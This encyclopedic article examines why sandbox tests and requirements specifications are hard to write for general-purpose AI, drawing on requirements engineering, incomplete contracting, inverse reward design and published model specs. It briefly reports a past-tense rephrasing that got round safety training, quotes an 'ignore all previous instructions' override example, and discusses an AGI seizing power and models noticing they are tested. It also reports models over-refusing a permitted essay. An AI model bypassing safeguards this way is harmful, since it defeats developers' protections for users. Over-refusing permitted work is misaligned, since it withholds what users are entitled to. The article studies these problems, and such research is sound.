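# Sandbox testing and requirements specification for general-purpose AI systems

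## General-purpose systems, sandboxes and specifications

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, and people use it in settings its maker did not fix in advance. Before releasing a machine, engineers ordinarily write down what it must do, which is called requirements specification, and test it where it can do no damage. For software, this usually means a sandbox, a closed-off copy of the environment where the software will run. Both practices depend on knowing that environment, but nobody knows all the environments in which a general-purpose system will run, and new ones keep being added after release.

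In August 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, published a post on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to adapt to a very wide range of situations. MIRI argued that users will have reason to employ such a machine in more and more environments, and that this "makes it hard to construct valid sandbox tests and requirements specifications" (MIRI 2014). The argument requires only variety of use, so it already applies to today's systems, whether or not they count as artificial general intelligence.

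That variety has a commercial cause. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment advised by nominees of more than 30 countries, distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, a trained network that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. One company can train a model and another can build a customer-service chatbot on it, so the people who know the model best may never see where it is used. A small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. According to the report, this makes it hard for developers and regulators to track the full range of uses, and makes comprehensive testing before release very hard.

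### A narrow system for comparison

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how an engineer can describe the surroundings of a camera system before anyone builds it. The system's only job is to look for obstacles on a railway line. Engineers call such a declared set of conditions an operational design domain. The most important part is the clearance gauge, the area close to the track. A stretch of track has a category (regional, high-speed or freight) and a list of segments, each with a length, a radius of curvature and a direction. A signal has a type, a state, a distance along the track, an offset to the left or right and a height. The description covers weather, roads that cross the line, vehicles and other actors in the same way. Wiesbrock then sorts each continuous quantity into a few classes, such as short, medium and long. Every situation on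 the line then falls into exactly one cell of a large but finite grid, and each cell is an abstract test case.

The job can also be measured with few variables. To provide a human benchmark for such detectors, Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, published 711 measurements of train drivers from controlled experiments. They varied the train's speed, the obstacle's size and colour contrast, and the train protection system, and recorded the driver's reaction time and distance to the obstacle.

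The narrow case is still difficult. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), a paper from a German project on driverless regional trains, calls safety on unrestricted track "still unsolved in general". Wiesbrock would like to refine the grid until all situations within a cell are equally likely to make the detector fail, but admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources. A railway engineer at least knows what kinds of facts belong in the description, and can add fog if someone has forgotten it, whereas for a general-purpose system even the kinds of facts to include are an open question.

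Here, "environment" means everything outside the system that determines its inputs and the effects of its outputs: physical surroundings, users, data, tools, rules and other systems. For the obstacle detector, this includes the deer on the track. It also includes the brakes, because an alarm can't prevent a collision if the brakes respond too late.

### One model in three workplaces

An invented example makes the contrast concrete. A developer trains one assistant model, and three customers build on it.

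In a hospital pharmacy, the assistant reads a patient's medication list and drafts answers to pharmacists' questions about doses. Its environment includes the patient records, the hospital's drug list, the pharmacist who may or may not check the draft, and the patient whom the answer ultimately affects. In a payroll office, the assistant reads timesheets and tax codes and prepares payments. Its environment includes tax law, which changes, and a bank connection that carries out the payments. A software company uses the assistant as a coding agent that edits files, runs commands and installs packages without a person approving every step. Its environment includes the repository, the test suite and any text it encounters in other people's code.

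Suppose a value is missing and the assistant fills the gap with a plausible default. This is routine for the coding agent, because programmers use placeholder values all the time and the next test run will usually expose a bad one. In the payroll office, the same behavior produces a wrong payment, which a clerk can correct the following month. In the pharmacy, it can produce an overdose if the missing value is a child's weight. The same model does the same thing in all three places, and inspecting the output alone would not distinguish the harmless case from the dangerous one.

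A requirement is a condition that people want to hold in the world once the system is in use. In the pharmacy, the requirement is that no patient receives a dose that is dangerous for someone of that weight. A specification states how the system itself must behave, in terms of its inputs and outputs. For instance, if the record contains no weight, the assistant must ask for one and give no dose. Because the specification covers only inputs and outputs, the assistant can meet it and a patient can still come to harm, for example if a nurse typed the weight in pounds. A blanket rule that the assistant must never fill in a missing value would also make the coding agent close to useless.

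### Sandboxes and the things people confuse with them

In computer security a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program may touch. AI researchers use the word more loosely, and Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, complain that a shared name for simulators, digital copies of equipment and supervised trials gives reviewers little basis for judging the evidence. Their own definition asks for a controlled environment with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and record-keeping. In short, a sandbox is a bounded, instrumented test environment in which a system can act without causing harm outside it. They write it as a list of eight parts:

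S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

For the payroll assistant, the parts might be as follows. The system under test (U) is the assistant with its tools. The model of the environment (E) is a copy of the payroll database with invented employees. The boundary (B) is the set of network rules that keep the assistant from reaching any real bank. The conditions the tester can vary (C) include timesheets, tax codes and deliberate faults. The monitoring (M) logs every query and payment order, and the intervention (I) is a switch that halts the run. The record kept for review (A) includes the software versions. The remaining risk (R) includes whatever the copy leaves out, such as a distressed employee who phones about a missing payment or a manager who asks for an exception by email.

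A benchmark and a simulator each lack some of these parts, and a regulatory sandbox is a different kind of thing. The table applies Singh and colleagues' distinctions to the payroll case.

| | What it is | In the payroll office | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, for comparing systems | 500 questions about tax codes with known answers | Behaviour outside the fixed tasks |
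| Simulator | A modelled world that responds to what the system does | A program that invents timesheets and reacts to each payment run | That the real office responds as the model does |
| Sandbox | A bounded experiment around the system, with monitors, a means of stopping it and records | The copied database, the blocked bank connection, the logs and the halt switch | Anything outside the conditions that the testers modelled, measured and contained |
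| Regulatory sandbox | A legal trial under an authority's supervision | A limited trial on real salaries, on terms agreed with a regulator | That the system works, or that it is safe |

Testers can freely combine the technical kinds. For example, they can run a benchmark inside a sandbox whose environment is a simulator, and much testing of AI agents works this way.

Regulatory sandboxes come from finance, where regulators used them to let firms try new products under supervision. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) mentions studies in which they reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology. These benefits to firms and investors are little evidence of whether the products were sound. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework in which a competent authority lets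 a provider develop, train, validate and test an innovative system for a limited time, where appropriate in real-world conditions, under a plan that both have agreed. Its *Chapter VI* requires every member state to have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027. A company may do excellent technical testing in a regulatory sandbox, but Singh and colleagues warn that people mistake participation for technical validation. Using the word "sandbox" for both regulatory programmes and technical test environments can only encourage this mistake.

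Coverage is the extent to which the tests include the kinds of situation that can occur in use. If all the invented employees in the payroll sandbox draw a fixed monthly salary, the tests do not cover the night worker whose shift runs across the end of the tax year. Other gaps are harder to see. Few testers would have listed grammatical tense as a feature of the environment, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simple rephrasings, such as putting a harmful request into the past tense, got round a model's safety training.

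A test set can cover every kind of input and still give a misleading accuracy if the proportions are wrong. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. On average, a tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures will measure 86%. In Germany, which by Wiesbrock's figures has about three dogs for every four cats, the true accuracy is 90.7%. Only a test set with those proportions, called a representative test set, would produce this figure directly. Weighting the results would also work, but the tester would need to know the proportions. Those can be found by counting cats and dogs, but nobody has a count of the situations in which people will use a general-purpose assistant next year.

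A deployment claim is a statement about how a system will behave in use, inferred from test results. For example, a tester might infer the deployment claim "In this office the assistant will send no payment without a clerk's approval" from the test result "In 2,000 simulated pay runs the assistant sent no payment without a clerk's approval". Singh and colleagues hold that the result supports the claim only as far as the stated assumptions justify the inference, including the assumption that the simulated office resembles the real one in the respects that matter. "The assistant does not act without approval" is a much broader claim when made about the model wherever it is used, and the pay runs did not test the model in other settings, such as pharmacies.

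### The argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014; draft dated 2011), is an early account of how generality affects safety checks. It begins with machines whose designers can imagine what will happen. The designer of a toaster imagines bread and a heating element. Putting cloth in the toaster may start a fire, because the design then operates in a context nobody imagined. The engineers of a nuclear reactor also imagine valves failing, computers failing and the core heating up, and they build the reactor so that none of these ends in catastrophe.

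Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, already breaks with this pattern. Its programmers could not enter a good move for every position because there are far too many, and a program made of their own preferred moves would have played no better than they did. They gave up predicting its individual moves, but they were justifiably confident about the distant consequences, that the moves would tend to lead to a win.

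A general system has to act safely across thousands of contexts, including some that neither its designers nor its users envisaged. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that there may be no compact description of good behaviour itself in these contexts. One can only specify behaviour by its results, for example that the consequences do not harm humans, and such a specification is effective only if the system itself works out the consequences of its actions. They conclude that "we must verify what the system is trying to do", because we can no longer verify its "safe behavior in all operating contexts". They also argue that any such check must never pass an unsafe AI, and they regard relying on a weaker check as merely hoping that the AI is safe.

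The negative half of this argument has held up well. Bengio and colleagues reach much the same view from current evidence, that testing before release cannot anticipate every way in which a system may fail. The proposed remedy, verifying what a system is trying to do, has held up less well. It requires looking inside the system, and Bengio and colleagues describe the available techniques for explaining a model's outputs as unreliable and sometimes misleading. The example of Deep Blue also makes the remedy look easier than it is, because the rules of chess define a win exactly and describe the whole board, whereas nobody has an exact definition of harm to humans or a full description of a hospital. A good aim would also not be enough, since an assistant trying to give the right dose will give the wrong one if it mistakes pounds for kilograms.

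Companies and governments therefore still rely in part on tests of behaviour when they decide whether to release a model. They first need to know what a test in one environment shows about behaviour in another. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a blog essay from Cold Takes, gives car safety as the favourable case, because crashing test cars gives a manufacturer a fairly good indication of what happens in a real crash. It is much less clear what results from the payroll sandbox indicate about the payroll office, let alone about the pharmacy. Both are harder to judge if the model can recognise that it is in a test.

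The other question is how to limit the set of environments. The developer of an assistant has no equivalent of the line and clearance gauge that the railway engineer could start from. The developer would have to refuse some uses, sample what users actually do, or find some property of the model that holds in every environment.

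## Why a specification depends on the environment

In the pharmacy example, the assistant can meet its specification exactly and a child can still receive an overdose, because a nurse typed the weight in pounds. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system must achieve, has had a formula for this since the 1990s. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, set it out in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997):

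K, S ⊢ R

K stands for the environment assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts K and S can deduce R without knowing anything else about the environment. Zave sums up the paper by saying that, for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift to explain the relation, with E in place of the K in the formula above. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor. The control program can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, so whether the car stops level also depends on the equipment. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore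 leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the owner fits a weaker brake that lets the car rise 12 inches after the motor stops, the same program will leave it 3.75 inches above the floor.

### The pharmacy assistant in symbols

In the pharmacy, R is the requirement that no patient receives a dangerous dose. S includes the rule that the assistant must ask for a missing weight. S might also include a rule that, if the record contains a weight, the assistant may propose at most the hospital's limit per kilogram multiplied by that weight. K must contain the remaining assumptions: that the number in the record is the patient's weight in kilograms, that the hospital's limit is correct, and that the nurse gives the proposed dose and no other.

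Suppose the limit is 10 milligrams per kilogram and the child weighs 20 kilograms, so the highest safe dose is 200 milligrams. If the nurse entered the weight in pounds, as 44, the assistant may propose 440 milligrams. The assistant has met S, and the error is entirely in K.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, give three rules that prevent us from avoiding K by using R itself as the specification. A specification may mention only what the machine can observe, constrain only what the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened. Their example is a zoo turnstile, where the requirement is that nobody enters without paying. The machine receives a signal when a visitor pushes the barrier or inserts a coin, but not when a visitor has entered. It can only lock and unlock the barrier, so it cannot make anyone pay. Similarly, the assistant never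 sees the patient take the medicine, so "no patient receives a dangerous dose" cannot be an instruction to it.

K is also hard to write. Jackson points out that it must describe the environment as it will be once the system is running, and that a new system can change people's habits in ways that are difficult to predict. For example, "A pharmacist checks every draft" may be true in the first week but stop being true after six months of correct drafts. K and S must also be consistent with each other, because contradictory statements entail any conclusion, including that every dose is safe.

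In *No More Garbage In*, a lecture on checking formal models, Zave and Nelson (2023) say that experts' mistakes almost always come from faulty knowledge of the environment. In one simplified example, a program measures waiting time with a clock that counts to 255 and then restarts at 0. After 288 ticks the clock shows a wait of 32, so the program wrongly treats the minimum wait of 64 as unfinished. A verification tool had accepted the program as correct because the model did not represent the time that passes between data packets.

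### One specification for many environments

A general-purpose system needs the relation to hold everywhere its customers use it. For every environment e:

Kₑ, S ⊢ Rₑ

The assumptions and the requirement change from one environment to the next, but the specification S is the same for all of them because the developer releases one model. S can contain conditions, such as "in a code repository, use placeholder values; in a pharmacy, never do so", but these work only if the input shows which environment the system is in.

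Zave met a mild form of this problem when she tried to prove the correctness of Chord, a method by which computers form a network without a central administrator. A realistic K would have included the rates at which computers join and fail in each use of Chord. She did not have those rates, and could not have done a separate proof for each use anyway. She therefore assumed that failures practically never leave a computer without a working neighbour. She justified this by noting that an administrator who sees the assumption fail can adjust the settings until it holds. Her solution suits Chord because R is the same in every network and an administrator can make K true again. A general-purpose AI system has different requirements in a pharmacy and a payroll office, and a member of the public chatting with it at home has no administrator.

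No assistant can meet the requirements of two environments that produce the same input but need incompatible outputs. Suppose a hospital pharmacist and an anonymous member of the public on a website both ask for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. They type the same words, and nothing else in the input differs. Doctors at the hospital sometimes prescribe more than the leaflet allows to patients under close monitoring, and the pharmacist needs the higher figure at once. On the website, some people who ask would treat a maximum as a target, and a few intend to harm themselves, so the assistant must give no figure above the leaflet's limit.

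1. S can make the output depend only on the input, which means the whole conversation, any instructions from the company that built the application, and any results from tools.
2. The hospital and the website produce the same input.
3. In the hospital, only answers that contain the higher figure satisfy the requirement. On the website, only answers without it do.
4. No answer both contains the figure and omits it.
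5. Whatever S permits for this input therefore violates one of the two requirements. If S permits no output at all, no machine can meet it, since even silence is an output and leaves the pharmacist without the figure.

Randomizing the response does not help either. If the assistant gives the figure with probability p, it fails on the website with probability p and in the hospital with probability 1 − p, so the two failure rates add up to at least 1. A more capable model could guess which environment is more common and fail less often on average, but it could not satisfy both requirements because the input does not show which environment it is in.

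Jackson and Zave made the core of this argument in 1995, using the example of a turnstile at a zoo. They noted that if the turnstile sent the same signal for a push and a coin, the machine controlling it could not distinguish the two, even though they are different events in the zoo. Jackson gives another example, in which a customer wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. A conventional lift cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program can meet this requirement.

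The conflict depends on the exact requirements. If the pharmacist needed only the limit stated in the leaflet, one answer could serve both people. When no single answer works in every environment, someone has to change the input, the set of environments or the requirements.

The developer can add information to the input, for instance by having a hospital login attach a line stating that the user is a pharmacist. This helps only if outsiders cannot produce the same line by typing "I am a pharmacist". Jackson calls such changes environment engineering, since they alter the equipment around the machine. They also add to K, which now includes the assumption that pharmacists do not share passwords or leave their screens unlocked.

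Alternatively, the developer can exclude an environment, for example by selling the assistant to hospitals and closing the public website. Wiesbrock suggests that a written model of the operating conditions can also serve as a requirements document, in which customers state how they picture the environment and what quality they expect there. This approach suits a railway camera, but a general-purpose system would lose much of its value to buyers if the developer excluded every environment that conflicts with another.

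The remaining option is to weaken a requirement. The hospital could accept an answer that sends the pharmacist to its own handbook, or the website's owner could accept that some visitors will see the higher figure. The first choice makes a patient on the ward wait and the second puts a stranger at risk, and logic alone can't determine which is better. Developers make many such choices for all uses at once in the model specs they publish.

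### Contracts with gaps

Each of these remedies works only if somebody has noticed the conflict, which is unlikely if nobody has listed the environments. Economists and lawyers know a similar problem from contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a designer's reward function to an employment contract. A reward function is a rule that scores every action in every state of the world, and an AI system learns to maximise that score.

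An ideal contract would fix the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts have gaps because people fail to imagine some circumstances, find others too costly to write down, and omit facts that no court could verify. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

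Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and a vase later appears in its path. The robot earns rewards only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract also mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract and the mover can work out what they are. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms outside the reward function. They consider writing the norms in as hopeless as writing a complete contract, since the norms that apply depend on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, for example, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients hold it sacred. The system would instead have to learn to predict what the community around it would condemn.

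They also take from economics a reason to doubt that a longer specification is always safer. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores gets more test preparation and less of whatever the test does not measure. In the payroll office, a reward for payments per hour would discourage the assistant from querying an odd timesheet. Sometimes it is better to reward the measurable part of a job less, or not at all.

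The comparison assumes that the worker has a reason to respect the implied terms. A mover who breaks a vase may lose money, their job or their reputation, and may feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that outside penalties are hard to transfer to a machine, and suggest building in a penalty for any action the system predicts people would judge wrongful. The proposal also assumes that the system can tell which community's norms apply. Pharmacists expect a full answer from a colleague about a dose, while most people would expect caution towards a stranger, so norms do not help when both ask the same question and the system cannot tell who is asking.

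Later work, including *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), adopted the comparison, which explains why gaps arise but does not fill them. Language models have since supplied part of what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked for. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing can output the answer that a mover should walk around a vase, even without being given a rule about vases. It is less certain that the model will act on that answer. For example, the past-tense rephrasing got around a model's safety training, even though the norm against helping is the same in either tense.

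### An objective as evidence

Another response to gaps is to have the system rely less on its written objective outside the situations it was meant for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for a robot. An engineer, Alice, wants the robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths, avoiding grass where possible. She does not think of lava, so her objective does not penalize it, and a robot that takes the objective literally may drive into lava.

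Hadfield-Menell and colleagues score a route ξ as wᵀφ(ξ). Here φ(ξ) lists the features of the route, such as its length and the amount of grass and lava on it, and w gives each feature a weight. Alice wrote the weights w̃, but her true wishes are w*, and M̃ is the map she had in mind. They assume that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)])

where E is the average over the routes that a robot with objective w̃ would take on M̃. In words, Alice is more likely to write an objective if it leads to good routes, by her true standards, on the map she was thinking of. The number β expresses how good she is at choosing objectives. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w*, given what she wrote. Her map contains no lava, so sets of weights that differ only on lava explain her choice equally well. What she wrote is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain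 about it as it was at the start.

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose that each step takes 1 point off the score, that the direct route has 5 steps, including one across lava, and that a detour has 9. The weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. Because the average weight is 0, a robot that maximises its expected score takes the direct route, which scores −5, over the detour, which scores −9. A robot that compares worst cases takes the detour, because the direct route could score −15. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used worst-case planning. The result of this method depends on what counts as a score of zero. In their trials, the average features of routes on the original map worked best as the reference point.

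The tests used a simulated grid world. The original map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It also did well when it received only 50 raw sensor values and no indicator for lava. The robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

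The method requires knowing which environment the designer had in mind, and its list of candidate objectives must include something close to the true one. It assumes that designers make random errors, but a real designer may overlook the same kind of thing every time. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

Researchers have since eased some of these limits. The 2017 experiments required the true objective to be a weighted sum of features, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any form for which approximate Bayesian inference is feasible. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the system asks the user about the situations where it is most uncertain, so it need not avoid them. However, *Active Inverse Reward Design* still treats the original environment as fixed and known, and no developer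 of a general-purpose model could fully describe the environments that everyone involved had in mind while building it. The method also gives no warning about a new situation unless it looks different to the machine. Lava produces unusual sensor readings, but the method would miss the change from the pharmacist to the anonymous visitor because their questions look exactly the same.

### The dispute over engineering specifications for AGI

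Engineers who build bridges and missile guidance systems write detailed specifications, and AI researchers disagree about whether to do the same. In 2021 Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment, wrote on Twitter that the wholesale rejection of safety practices from other fields was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that smart people had ever made. A year later he imagined hundreds of pages of documentation setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for various areas of application. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes (2026) replies that no such document could work for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Byrnes, a safety researcher, was a physicist from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor package for use inside the sun's corona.

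There is a good case for Achiam's view. Writing a specification forces people to find out what they don't know, and Jackson likewise regards describing the environment, and checking the description with experts, as a vital way to understand it. Achiam's document could also set separate tolerances for different environments, such as one wrong unit in a million drafts for the pharmacy, and investigators could then measure whether the assistant stays within them. Other parts of the engineering tradition don't need a complete specification. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) lists statistics, the investigation of incidents and near misses, failure analysis, probabilistic risk assessment and long-term maintenance planning. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg propose extending requirements engineering to machines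 far more capable than people, arguing that such a machine could do serious harm if nobody can state its goals precisely.

Engineers at Byrnes's old firm knew that a sensor had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with limited noise and drift, within stated environmental conditions. He contrasts this with an imagined AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. Nobody could have written down the right behaviour in advance, which is why a machine that can work it out is valuable.

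Byrnes accepts that a document stating only what the machine must not do, such as break the law, might count as a specification. But he says nobody knows how to engineer a system to follow it with the kind of understanding a sensor designer has, and that 300 pages of text would not supply that understanding. A commenter on his post suggested a more modest aim, such as getting a model to succeed 99.99% of the time on one narrow task. Byrnes compared this to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but might be only 10% reliable, or not reliable at all, in cold rain. He thinks language models have become fairly reliable in familiar situations but remain fragile in strange ones.

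Byrnes calls the engineers' practices a bare minimum. The solar sensor had to work the first time it entered the corona, and he thinks AGI will have to behave well the first time it has an opportunity to seize power irreversibly. He thinks gradual progress would not remove this difficulty, because a safe sandbox will still differ greatly from a world with millions of fast, cooperating AGIs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) shares the premise that, for severe risks, developers cannot wait to see the harm before deciding how to prevent it. Byrnes supposes that the specification and the tests would have to concern the machine's motivation or disposition more than its actions, but says he does not know how to write them.

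Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can write Kₑ. In the pharmacy, people can list the assumptions, check them and notice when one fails, so Achiam's documentation is useful there even if incomplete. An AGI that founded companies would keep changing its own environment by inventing products and markets, so nobody could write K for it in advance. Byrnes's argument is stronger for such a machine, but it does not count against written specifications for an assistant with a defined job. Even the short prohibition on breaking the law depends on the environment, because a pharmacy may be allowed to sell a medicine without a prescription in one country but not in another, and a customer's message may not show which country it comes from.

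## Behaviour specifications written for all uses

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish one long document, called a behaviour specification, on how their models should behave everywhere. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. The companies cannot write a separate specification for every pharmacy, payroll office and private chat in which people will use their models, so they rely on the businesses that build on the models to add local requirements.

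### Who may change what

OpenAI (2025) opens the Model Spec of 27 October with three general principles: give users and businesses as much freedom as is safe, minimise harm, and choose sensible defaults. The first two conflict when someone asks for help hurting another person. OpenAI therefore gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. The table lists the levels from highest to lowest. A deployer is a business that builds an application on someone else's model; OpenAI calls it a "developer".

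| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody, by any message | No instructions for building a bomb |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in a message to the model | OpenAI | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | The deployer, in its prompt | OpenAI | A maths tutor gives hints and no full solutions |
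| User | The person in the conversation | OpenAI and the deployer | A request to discuss only vegetarian recipes |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | The deployer or the user, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

Text that the model reads in a web page, a quoted document or a tool's output has no authority unless someone with authority grants it some. This matters for the coding agent, which constantly reads files written by strangers.

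OpenAI also sets some defaults at the user level, including truthfulness and objectivity, and only an explicit instruction can change them. It considers it impractical for the model to work out all such behaviour from the general principles, and thinks this would make the model less predictable. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. This is sensible for an agent about to delete files, but it can do harm when a person urgently needs an answer.

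The deployer's prompt is text that the business writes once and the application sends with every conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt describes the user as a ninth-grade pupil in an algebra class and forbids the tutor from revealing solutions. If the pupil types "ignore all previous instructions", the model should still give only a hint. In another, a recipe app's prompt mentions only recipes and culinary advice, and the model should decline a request for sports news because answering would violate the spirit of the prompt.

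The same mechanism can distinguish the hospital pharmacist from the anonymous visitor to a website. The hospital's prompt can state that users are pharmacists who need the higher dose limit, and the website's prompt can forbid giving any dose above the leaflet's limit. In the relation K, S ⊢ R, OpenAI supplies the part of S that is common to all uses and the hospital supplies the rest, so the hospital must know its own environment and write down what matters about it. OpenAI cannot do this for the hospital, and acknowledges that a model reached through its programming interface cannot determine whether there is a user separate from the deployer.

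OpenAI gives deployers wide latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose business. This argument has little force in a hospital pharmacy, because patients on the ward did not choose the assistant, do not use it themselves, and cannot go elsewhere if its prompt is badly written.

Anthropic's arrangement is broadly similar. It names three "principals" on whose behalf Claude acts: Anthropic itself, deployers (whom it calls operators) and users. Anthropic may also issue guidelines on subjects such as medical advice or cybersecurity. These guidelines often contain knowledge that Claude lacks. Claude should put them before general helpfulness, but they must never conflict with Claude's constitution. According to Fortune (2026), the 2023 constitution was a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms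 of service. The January 2026 version includes hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack.

### Searching a specification for faults

A specification meant for all uses will contain rules that nobody has tried out together. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for the resulting faults using requests that forced a model to trade one good value off against another. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude, and had three models (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) write user requests based on these pairs.

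Many of these requests were too mild to force a choice, so the models also wrote variants in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one, a user who will address the board in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Doing the task as asked conflicts with the good of the business. After removing refusals and incomplete outputs, Zhang and colleagues had more than 410,000 requests and chose a varied subset of 300,000.

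Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. To compare the answers, Claude 4 Opus first wrote a scale for each request and value, describing seven possible answers from 0, which strongly opposes the value, to 6, which strongly favours it. It was then possible to match each real answer to the nearest description. The disagreement on a request x among a set of models M is

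D(x, M) = max over v ∈ {v₁, v₂} of SD(rᵢᵛ, i ∈ M)

where rᵢᵛ is the score of model i's answer on value v, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high from 1.5 upwards. For example, D reaches exactly 1.5 if six models score 2 on a value, the other six score 5, and the scores on the second value are no more spread out. On more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests at least two models differed significantly, and on more than 70,000 most of them diverged substantially.

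Models from different companies may disagree only because the companies have different aims, but OpenAI trains all five of its models towards the same Model Spec, so disagreement among them is more informative. If the text is unclear, training will reward inconsistent behaviour and the models can learn different interpretations. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on the April 2025 Model Spec, the only detailed specification then public. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and judged whether each answer from OpenAI's models complied. The researchers flagged an answer if a majority of the three found it non-compliant or could not tell.

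| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one of the five answers flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All generated requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Requests with high disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Requests with high disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The paper's headline figure, that violations were 5 to 13 times more frequent under high disagreement, refers to the last column. The lower number is the rise from 1.1% to 5.1%, a factor of 4.6. The higher number comes from sorting requests by how much OpenAI's models disagreed. All five answers failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

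Zhang and colleagues regard these joint failures as signs of a fault in the document, because if the rules are clear, at least one of five very different answers should pass. This is plausible, but requests on which models disagree may also be harder, so that all five fail a sound rule. The judges are another weakness, since they agreed with one another on only about 70% of answers and o3 judged some of its own. When a single judge's objection was enough to flag an answer, the joint failure rate at the highest disagreement rose from 9.7% to 49.4%. The link between disagreement and joint failure is therefore more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

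Reading the flagged cases turned up several kinds of fault:

- **Contradiction.** A user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Giving it violates the safety rules, while refusing violates the rule to assume best intentions. The section on prohibited content did not list the risk in question, so the text did not settle which rule should win.
- **Ambiguity.** A parent wants a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The model supplied one that contained no false statements. To o3 this complied with the rule on factual accuracy, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two established theories broke it.
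- **Lack of detail.** A user in danger asks how to make a weapon for self-defence from household items. All five models refused to explain how to build a firearm. Some added safer ways to protect oneself and others added nothing, yet all the answers passed, because the document had no rule to tell a useful refusal from a useless one.

The method misses conflicts between the rules and the models' behaviour when the models agree. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The judges found that this broke the rule to present views from any point of the opinion spectrum, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the document tells models to write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. Even if the refusal was right and the rule was wrong, looking for disagreement would not have revealed the conflict, which was found only because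 the answers could be checked against a written rule.

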